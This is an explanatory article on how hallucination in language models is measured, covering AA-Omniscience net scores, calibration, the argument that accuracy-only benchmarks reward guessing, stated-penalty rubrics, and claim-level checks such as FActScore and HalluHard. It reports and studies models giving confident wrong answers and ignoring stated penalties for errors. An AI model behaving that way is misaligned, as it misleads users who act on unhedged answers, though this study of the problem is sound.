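When the benchmark came out in November 2025, GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the best accuracy, only 39%, and had a hallucination rate of 81%. This means that of the 61 questions in every 100 that it didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 81%, or about 49, so its net score was about −10. The table shows the same calculation for three other models, using accuracies and hallucination rates from Jackson and colleagues and their launch announcement. The last column uses a penalty of 0.5.

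| At launch | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Net score | With a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31 | 5 | 21 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39 | 0 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22 | −6 | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 | −10 | 14 |
| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only three of the 36 models, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and (narrowly) Grok 4, scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to 0.5. All four models in the table would then beat one that always abstains, and GPT-5 would overtake Claude Haiku 4.5.

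They add that no real model behaved like this, since the lowest attempt rate was 42%. By autumn 2026, MiniCPM5-1B came close. Its hallucination rate of 1% implies only about one wrong answer per 100 questions, so its net score cannot have been much below zero. That score would have ranked near the top when the benchmark launched, but by autumn 2026 the best net score on the same version was 44, recorded by Artificial Analysis for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

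### Scores since the launch

Net scores have risen quickly. Shortly after the launch, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 13 points, a lead that The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes mainly to the model's accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later led with 33, and in June Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5 at 40. On the current version, which uses a revised question set, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67.

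| Leading model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (November 2025) | 36% | 48% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025) | 54% | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (early 2026) | about 55% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 65% | 64% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026, v1.1) | 79% | about 57% | 67 |

The leaders' accuracy has more than doubled, but their hallucination rates show no clear trend. Most of the gain comes from more correct answers. The main exception is Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but guessed much less.

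Small differences between scores published on different dates mean little. The accuracy and hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis published for Claude Fable 5 in September imply a net score of about 43, not 40. One likely reason is that Artificial Analysis changed its grading in August, which it said had slightly raised scores (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The Fable results also include answers from another model, because Anthropic's system reroutes questions that its safety filters flag. In June this happened in about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which then combined ten benchmarks. Most of the rerouted questions were scientific.

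A net score can also stay level while a model's behavior changes. When Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5, the newer model had a higher accuracy and a higher hallucination rate:

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Wrong | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 72.6% |
| Net score | 43.4 | 43.4 |

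Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more correct answers and 1.8 more wrong ones than the older model, which cancel out if each wrong answer subtracts one point. On this evidence, someone who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than a correct answer does good should prefer the older model. A net score can also rise along with the hallucination rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5's net score was 7 points above its predecessor's, but its hallucination rate rose to 50% because it answered more often when unsure.

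Which model is best today depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly but guesses far less often. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the model's hallucination rate of 4.2% was the lowest of any model with an accuracy of at least 45%. Its accuracy is at most about 66%, because otherwise its net score would be among the top three. At an accuracy between 45% and 66%, a hallucination rate of 4.2% means only one or two wrong answers per 100 questions.

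Fable 5.2 is ahead when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, but Gemini 4 Carbon would be ahead with a penalty of 4 or more. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would score about −29 and Gemini 4 Carbon at least 24. Fable 5.2 is the better source of facts for a user who can easily check answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon may be better for one who will act on answers without checking them.

### What a hallucination rate is a share of

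Claude Fable 5.2's 12 wrong answers per 100 questions can produce three different percentages:

- They are 12% of all the questions.
- They are about 13% of the 91 questions to which it gave a full answer, right or wrong. This is the formula in HalluLens.
- They are about 57% of the 21 questions it did not answer correctly. This is the formula in AA-Omniscience. Because the published scores are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

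Oddly, the last formula can give a model a worse rate when it answers more questions correctly. Fable 5.2 now abstains or gives a partial answer on nine questions in every 100. If it answered those nine correctly, it would have 88 correct answers and the same 12 wrong ones, and its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 100%.

This affects a widely used ranking, the Intelligence Index, which now combines nine benchmarks. It gives a weight of 10% to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate. If Fable 5.2 turned one abstention in every 100 questions into a correct answer, the accuracy part would add 0.10 points to the index. But the hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, which would subtract 0.14. The model would give more correct answers and no more wrong ones, but its index would fall slightly. Its net score, however, would rise by a point.

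Very small models can have rates almost as low as those of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon because they decline most questions. If LFM3-1.7B, whose rate is 8%, answered 5 of 100 questions correctly, it would also answer 7 or 8 incorrectly, so most of its answers would be wrong.

News reports often use the wrong denominator for hallucination rates. Voss's article says Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates 4.2% of the time, which makes the model look worse than it is, because it answered about half that share of all questions wrongly, or less. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* makes the same mistake about Gemini 3 Pro. It treats the model's 88% hallucination rate as a share of all answers, which is impossible because 54% of them were correct.

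OpenAI's published results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people meant to provoke hallucinations, also leave it unclear how often models abstain. In the system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) for its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reports that o4-mini had an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%. It describes the rate as how often the model hallucinated, but gives no formula. If the 48% is a share of all questions, o4-mini abstained on 16% of them. If it is a share of the questions o4-mini answered, the model abstained on about 31% of all questions.

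### Calibration

A model can abstain sensibly only if it can roughly estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A well-calibrated model is correct on 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence. Wei and colleagues measured calibration on SimpleQA in two ways.

In the first test, models were prompted to give their best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. The answers were then sorted into 15 bands by stated confidence, and accuracy was measured in each. Answers with higher stated confidence were more often correct, but the models were consistently overconfident, with accuracy well below the stated confidence.

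The other method infers a model's confidence from how often it repeats an answer, not from the confidence it reports. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times, at a setting that lets responses vary, and took the most common answer. If a model names the television station KVOS-TV in 60 of its 100 responses, its confidence in that answer is 60%. They then checked whether answers given 60% of the time were right about 60% of the time.

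For every model, answers it gave more frequently were more often correct. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, was the best calibrated: how often it gave an answer roughly matched how often that answer was correct. By both methods, o1-preview was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini, and GPT-4o better than GPT-4o mini.

The results of repeated questioning suggest that how often a model gives the same answer can indicate its uncertainty better than the percentage it states. However, this method takes 100 responses to judge one answer. Wei and colleagues also grouped answers by matching their text, so "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" would count as different answers and make the model seem less sure than it was.

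SimpleQA may also exaggerate overconfidence because it used GPT-4 models' mistakes to decide which questions to keep. Suppose a model is 75% confident in its answers to 100 questions and gets 75 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If a filter then removes 50 of the questions it got right, it will have 25 correct answers out of 50. It will seem badly overconfident, with 75% confidence and 50% accuracy, although the model hasn't changed. SimpleQA's filter was less severe, but it worked in the same direction, at least for those GPT-4 models.

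A model can be well calibrated without knowing much. If it gets 38% of questions right and states 38% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. For that, its confidence also has to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

These results are from 2024, and the models are now old. AA-Omniscience offers only indirect evidence about newer models because it records whether a model answers, not how confident it is, although Jackson and colleagues describe it as a test of "knowledge calibration". Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. It attempted nearly three-quarters of the questions it did not get right, even though the prompt stated that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer.

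A high hallucination rate does not necessarily mean that a model is overconfident. With a penalty of 1, a perfectly calibrated model with a 70% chance of being right on every question would do best to answer everything. It would have a net score of 40 and a hallucination rate of 100%. An overconfident model that estimated its chance at 95% could produce exactly the same responses and scores. To distinguish the two, a tester would have to ask for their confidence as well, or raise the penalty until a 70% chance is no longer worth taking and tell the models the new penalty.

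## Does ordinary scoring teach models to guess?

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang argue that it does in a September 2025 preprint, a revised version of which appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. They say pre-training makes a model make errors about facts that follow no pattern, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Later training could teach the model to abstain on those facts, but developers mostly compare models by accuracy, which gives no credit for abstaining. A model that guesses therefore scores higher than one that abstains.

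### Errors that come from training on text

The theory concerns base models, which have been pre-trained but not fine-tuned. The OpenAI preprint compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is at least as hard as judging, because a model that writes only valid statements can also be used to recognise them.

To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues imagine a finite set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. A classification test draws half its statements from the source of the training text, which they assume is free of errors, and half at random from the errors. Any base model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/E, and invalid otherwise. They prove that

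error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in classifying) − V/E − δ

V/E is usually tiny because there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and the frequency of those statements in the source.

The proof deals separately with the two ways to misclassify a statement:

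- The model labels an error valid. It must then have given that error a probability above 1/E, so it will sometimes write it.
- The model labels a valid statement invalid. If δ is small, the model gives invalid-labelled statements about as much probability as they have in the source. But the valid ones among them can receive at most V/E in total, so the rest goes to errors.

The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up only half of the classification test.

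Suppose the model has to state a person's birthday, which it never saw in training. It has no reason to prefer any date, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. Half of the test consists of valid answers, and it misclassifies all of them, so its error rate on the test is 50%. Since it labels nothing valid, δ is 0. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, when the model writes an answer. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

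Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pre-training, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling some of its probabilities. They point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

Training text mentions some birthdays often, some once and some never. The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate how much the model has not seen. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species recorded only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday examples in the training text are of birthdays that appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

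For facts with no pattern, the exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and E is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million examples but only 8% with a million. The bound is close to the best possible, because a program that memorises every fact it has seen and guesses at random on the rest has an error rate of about the singleton rate.

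This does not make hallucination inevitable. OpenAI's preprint gives the example of a program that could answer from a database and a calculator, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. The bound does not rule this out because the program is badly calibrated as a model of text. Not all errors come from missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", although a simple rule gives the answer. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

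### Why guessing wins

Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model to abstain when it would otherwise make up a person's birthday. But scoring by accuracy alone discourages abstaining, because a wrong guess scores the same as no answer, and even a random birthday has one chance in 365 of being right. Giving the model a search tool doesn't change this, because a wrong guess still isn't penalized when the search fails.

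OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

To find out how common such scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025. Eight came from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Nine of the ten gave no credit for abstaining.

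The exception was WildBench, in which a language model scores responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions are to give 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with flaws such as hallucinations. "I don't know" may therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

The survey covers prominent benchmarks, not a random sample. HELM's full collection has hundreds of tests, and in some of them "I don't know" is the right answer. The incentive to guess facts is also weaker in some of the ten benchmarks. IFEval, for example, tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count, which rarely requires obscure knowledge. Still, developers care about several of these benchmarks. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included results for SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam and the science benchmark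 GPQA.

### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, in which the prompt states how the benchmark will score each response. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, the confidence threshold for answering is t = L/(1 + L), whether or not the prompt states the penalty. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. (OpenAI's preprint pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) The table shows the average score from answering.

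| Chance of being right | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| 70% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer when the penalty is 1 or 3 and abstain when it is 9.

Negative marking is an old idea. Several Indian entrance exams use it, as the American SAT once did, and explain it in their instructions. Earlier hallucination research also penalized wrong answers, but mostly without mentioning the penalty in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to include a penalty and state it in the prompt. They think separate hallucination tests are too weak to offset the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

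If the prompt doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and a model tuned for a penalty of 1 will do badly under a penalty of 9. If the prompt does state it, a single model can in principle do best under every penalty by adjusting how confident it must be before it answers. Testers can then choose penalties arbitrarily, or even at random, without favouring models tuned to a particular level of caution.

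### The SimpleQA experiment

For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy for hallucination on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each model twice on each question, then asked it whether its two answers agreed. The system gave the first answer if they did and replied "I don't know" otherwise. The idea is that an invented answer is likely to change from one attempt to the next.

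This check can remove correct answers but can't add any, so it can only lower plain accuracy. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, and a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. But under the open rubric, the check raised every score.

The check raises the score when the number of wrong answers it removes, multiplied by the penalty L, is greater than the number of correct answers it removes. If it removes 10 correct answers per 100 questions, it must also remove at least 11 wrong answers when L is 1, 4 when L is 3, and 2 when L is 9.

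The article's results also show that the check improves the net score even when the penalty of 1 is hidden. (Horokh and Rizzo write in their lecture notes that the check loses on net score when the rubric is closed, but the published table shows a loss only in accuracy.) A benchmark can therefore reward this remedy without an open rubric, as long as it penalises errors.

Announcing the scoring rule gives the model a chance to change its behavior. When the prompt offered credit for abstaining, all four models abstained more often. Announcing the rule also makes poor scores easier to interpret. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses may have assumed that wrong answers weren't penalized. A model that guesses despite a stated penalty of 9 has either misjudged its chances or failed to apply the rule.

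### Do models follow a stated penalty?

The four models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) points out that at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains would have.

Other researchers found that models, mostly smaller or older ones, responded even less to stated penalties. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models about penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. At 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, yet the models answered almost everything. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 models never abstained on 1,273 medical questions under any of five penalty conditions. On GPQA's harder science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21% when the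 stated penalty was 100.

The models' stated confidence contained some information that they did not use when deciding whether to answer. Wang and colleagues asked the models how confident they were, then used that confidence to choose between answering and abstaining, with a threshold of L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved, but none reached 0, the score for always abstaining, because their stated confidence was too high.

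Moon's experiments show that a tester could easily mistake abstention for a response to the scoring rule. He tested 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 short factual questions. Some prompts contained only the scoring rule, while others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average abstention rates.

| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
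|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect on how often the models abstained, while changing the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, a stricter threshold made the models abstain slightly less. A tester who tried only the 75% threshold with the extra line would see 91% abstention and might conclude that the models were careful.

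One possible explanation is that the models could not estimate their chance of being right. To test this, Moon stated that chance in the prompt and asked the models whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.46. But when it answered questions without being told its chance of being right, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 percentage points.

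These failures are consistent with the argument of Kalai and colleagues, who predict that models trained to score well on accuracy will be poor at abstaining. A stated penalty can influence training only once developers try to score well under it. Whether models can learn the general rule is a harder question.

Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of the questions at 50%, but only 17% at 30%, a less strict threshold it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when he added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the share it answered at the 75% threshold rose to 93%, so what the model had learned depended on the wording of the prompt. These results come from one training method on one small model, and the first version of the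 method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, so they do not show that larger models would fail in the same way.

Training on a stated threshold gives a model an incentive to abstain when unsure, but it does not ensure that the model knows how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes this problem with a similar scoring rule.

### Do scoreboards really shape training?

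The weakest part of the argument is the claim that benchmark scoring leads models to guess. The *Nature* experiment changes how finished models are scored. It shows that scoring by accuracy would discourage a developer from adopting the consistency check, but not that it caused the models to guess. OpenAI itself says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and describes the incentives they create as one reason hallucinations persist.

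Fine-tuning may also teach models to guess. Developers often train a second model to predict which responses people prefer, and use its predictions as a reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that these reward models learn people's preference for fluent, confident answers over hedged ones. If so, a model could learn to guess confidently even if every public benchmark penalised errors.

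Developers whose models are scored on the same benchmarks also make different choices about guessing. On SimpleQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained far more often than GPT-4o. OpenAI later released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Accuracy scores may push developers towards models that guess, but evidently don't force developers to accept guessing.

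More evaluations have begun to penalize wrong answers. Horokh and Rizzo report that Anthropic used a penalty of 1, like the one in AA-Omniscience, in a 2026 evaluation. They also report Kalai's objection that a fixed penalty treats all mistakes alike, although a mistake about how many people an elevator can hold is worse than one about PGGB.

AA-Omniscience doesn't state its penalty, so it is not an open rubric. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a benchmark of how well models remember images and video, comes closer. In one version of its prompt, a correct answer earns 3 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should answer if it is more than 25% confident. In the other, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, which raises the threshold to 80%. However, the benchmark also counts responses that run out of space or lack the required format as abstentions, so some of its abstentions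 are not decisions to abstain.

Stating the scoring rule does not necessarily discourage guessing. Epoch AI's newer prompt for SimpleQA Verified rules out any penalty, so it is in effect an open rubric with L = 0 and gives developers no reason to train a model to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday may be writing a card or checking a patient's identity, and the question often doesn't show which. An open rubric tests whether a model can adjust its caution when asked, but doesn't establish how cautious it should be by default.

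A model could state its confidence along with its answer, but current models rarely give users a reliable warning. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40% of the time. An open rubric that scores responses only as correct, wrong or abstentions does not reward models for improving these warnings.

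## How is hallucination measured in long answers?

Most requests to a chatbot call for an explanation, a summary or code, not a single fact. An answer of several paragraphs can be mostly right and still cite a court case that never took place, so a tester learns very little from marking the whole answer correct or wrong. The standard method is to split the answer into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement, look for evidence on each, and count the claims that the evidence does not support.

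### From a paragraph to a score

Suppose a user asks about the fictional Harwick Museum, and a model replies: "The Harwick Museum opened in 1911 in a former cotton mill. Its founder, the chemist Edith Marlowe, left it 400 microscopes. It is the most charming small museum in the country." A tester might split and check the reply like this:

| Atomic claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Harwick Museum opened in 1911 | A local history gives 1911 | Supported |
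| The Harwick Museum opened in a former cotton mill | The same history describes a woollen mill | Not supported |
| Edith Marlowe founded the Harwick Museum | An obituary confirms it | Supported |
| Edith Marlowe was a chemist | The obituary confirms it | Supported |
| Edith Marlowe left the Harwick Museum 400 microscopes | No source mentions microscopes | Not supported |

The last sentence of the reply is an opinion, so the tester leaves it out. Three of the five claims have support, which gives a precision of 60% and a hallucination rate of 40%. Of the two unsupported claims, the one that calls the mill a cotton mill is false, but the microscopes mentioned in the other may well exist.

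Each claim has to make sense on its own, because a fragment such as "left it 400 microscopes" would be useless as a search query. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), a paper on programs that search the web and write reports, includes instructions for a model that splits text into claims. Under these instructions, each claim must be indivisible, verifiable and understandable out of context, and the model must not split a complex sentence if that would change its meaning.

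How finely the tester splits the answer also affects the score. "The Harwick Museum has a founder" and "The Harwick Museum opened in a former mill" are both true and both follow from the reply. Adding them as claims would raise the precision from 60% to 71% without changing the reply. *ElementCheck* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the later verdicts depend on how finely and faithfully the answer is split. It proposes checking the factual elements of each sentence instead, partly to reduce this instability.

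Models split text into claims reasonably well, but not exactly as people do. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compares models' claims with claims that people wrote for 635 sentences. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 81.8 out of 100, when it first rewrote the text to stand alone and then split it one sentence at a time. The score measures shared words, so a model also loses points for wording the same fact differently.

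### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced this method for checking long answers. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages, because biographies consist mostly of specific facts and Wikipedia covers people well. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted a list of atomic facts from each biography, and human annotators corrected it. Other annotators then compared each fact with Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score of one biography is

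supported facts / all facts in the biography

and a system's FActScore is the average over the biographies it wrote, leaving out any it declined to write.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI (with search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to write | 0.5% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Facts per biography | 26 | 35 | 41 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Approximate score without irrelevant facts | 49% | 65% | 85% |

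The last row is calculated from the published shares of each label. Irrelevant facts lower a FActScore even if they are true. This lowered PerplexityAI's score because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. To find out why it did not, Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were marked as unsupported only because Wikipedia did not mention them, though it probably would have if they were true. One example was a role for the actress Julia Faye in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Five were subjective statements and three were annotators' mistakes, so "not supported" does not always mean that a statement is false.

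Precision was lower for lesser-known people, falling from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT. It also fell towards the end of the biographies. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because writers usually put well-known facts such as nationality first, and because early errors lead to later ones. Short questions cannot reveal errors that result from earlier ones in the same answer. PerplexityAI's citations did not indicate accuracy, as 36.0% of its supported sentences had a citation, compared with 37.6% of its unsupported sentences.

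Checking one biography by hand cost $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia, shows them to a language model and asks whether each fact in the biography is true. The check needs these passages to be accurate. ChatGPT gave InstructGPT's biographies a score of 82% when it judged them from memory, almost twice the score from human checkers, but 48% when it could read the passages.

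The best automatic versions came within two points of the human score, but no single version did so for all three systems. One was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. These figures compare totals, in which a wrongly accepted fact cancels out a wrongly rejected one. When ChatGPT was used as the judge, it assessed individual facts better than a smaller model did, but its totals were sometimes further from the human score because most of its mistakes were in the same direction.

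Another weakness of FActScore, which Min and colleagues acknowledge, is that it measures precision but not coverage. For example, one biography of Mary I of England was accurate but never explained how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. In a later comparison, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, although GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT gave 37. A model can improve its score by writing only what it is sure of.

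### LongFact and SAFE

LongFact, a set of questions from 2024 that call for long answers on many topics, came with a metric meant to remove this advantage of short answers. It sets a target number of supported facts, K, and combines precision with progress towards the target. If an answer contains S supported facts and N unsupported ones, then

precision = S / (S + N)

recall = the smaller of S / K and 1

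F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with no supported facts scores 0. The table applies the formula to four imaginary answers, with a target of 10 facts.

| Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Precision | Recall | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 20 | 20 | 50% | 100% | 67% |

A one-fact answer no longer scores highest. But an answer with five facts and no errors scores the same as one with 20 errors, though few readers would consider them equally good. Scores also depend on the target, K. If K were 1, the one-fact answer would score 100% and the second answer 75%.

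LongFact's checker is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). According to *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), it uses a language model to split the answer into self-contained claims. For each claim, the model writes five Google queries in turn, reading the results of each before writing the next, and then decides whether the results support the claim. Because it searches Google, the method doesn't depend on Wikipedia.

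However, SAFE reads only the snippets on the search results page, not the pages themselves. It can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. In one case, a model cited a review article on leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, for a claim about their effect on a rare particle decay. The review discusses this effect, but the snippets described it only in general terms, so SAFE marked the claim as unsupported.

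Choosing which claims to check is also difficult. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), FActScore's way of extracting facts works only for biographies, and a step that removes irrelevant claims can also remove many checkable ones. VeriScore, a 2024 method meant to correct these faults, extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence and takes the surrounding sentences into account.

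By 2025 LongFact had become too easy for the best models. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of about 1% on it, even without web search. They attribute the low rate to LongFact's subjects, which the web covers thoroughly.

### HalluHard

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, is meant to be harder in several ways at once. It has 950 opening questions in four fields:

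- **Law (250 questions).** Most come from a study of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. A language model wrote another 50 in the style of past California bar exams, and a law student checked them.
- **Research (250).** GPT-5-mini wrote these from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of the papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have between 5 and 30.
- **Medicine (250).** GPT-5-mini wrote these from clinical guidelines that were public before 2023, such as those of NICE, the body that issues them in England.
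- **Coding (200).** These ask for help in Python, R, Scala or Elixir.

After the model answers the opening question, a second language model plays the user. It reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question, then another, so each conversation has three turns. Every request includes an instruction to cite sources in the text. For legal questions, each sentence that relies on an authority must end with a citation.

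The citations give the grader something definite to check. A model from OpenAI, GPT-5-mini, does most of the grading in these steps:

1. It extracts claims that have both a citation and some content attributed to the source.
2. It searches the web for the source and for evidence, up to five times, and stops when it has enough.
3. It opens the most promising results, typically up to two web pages and one PDF, and selects the passages closest to the claim, about 1,500 words in all.
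4. It gives one verdict on whether the source exists as described and another on whether the source supports the claim.

If the evidence is inconclusive, a model that can search the web checks the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if either its reference or its content fails. Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model correctly cites the original SimpleQA paper but writes that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA's rules exclude such questions, so the reference passes but the content fails.

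For law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is the number of failed claims divided by the number of claims the grader could check. To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions per field and drew five claims at random from each response, which gives at most 1,500 claims per model and field.

The grader checks each coding response as a whole rather than claim by claim, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the response. It looks for packages that do not exist, imports that fail, and functions or arguments that a package lacks, such as `read_jsonl` in the Python library pandas. A response with even one such error counts as a hallucination. The coding rate is therefore a share of responses, and the overall average combines it with three rates that are shares of claims.

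| Hallucination rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
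| GPT-5-thinking | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

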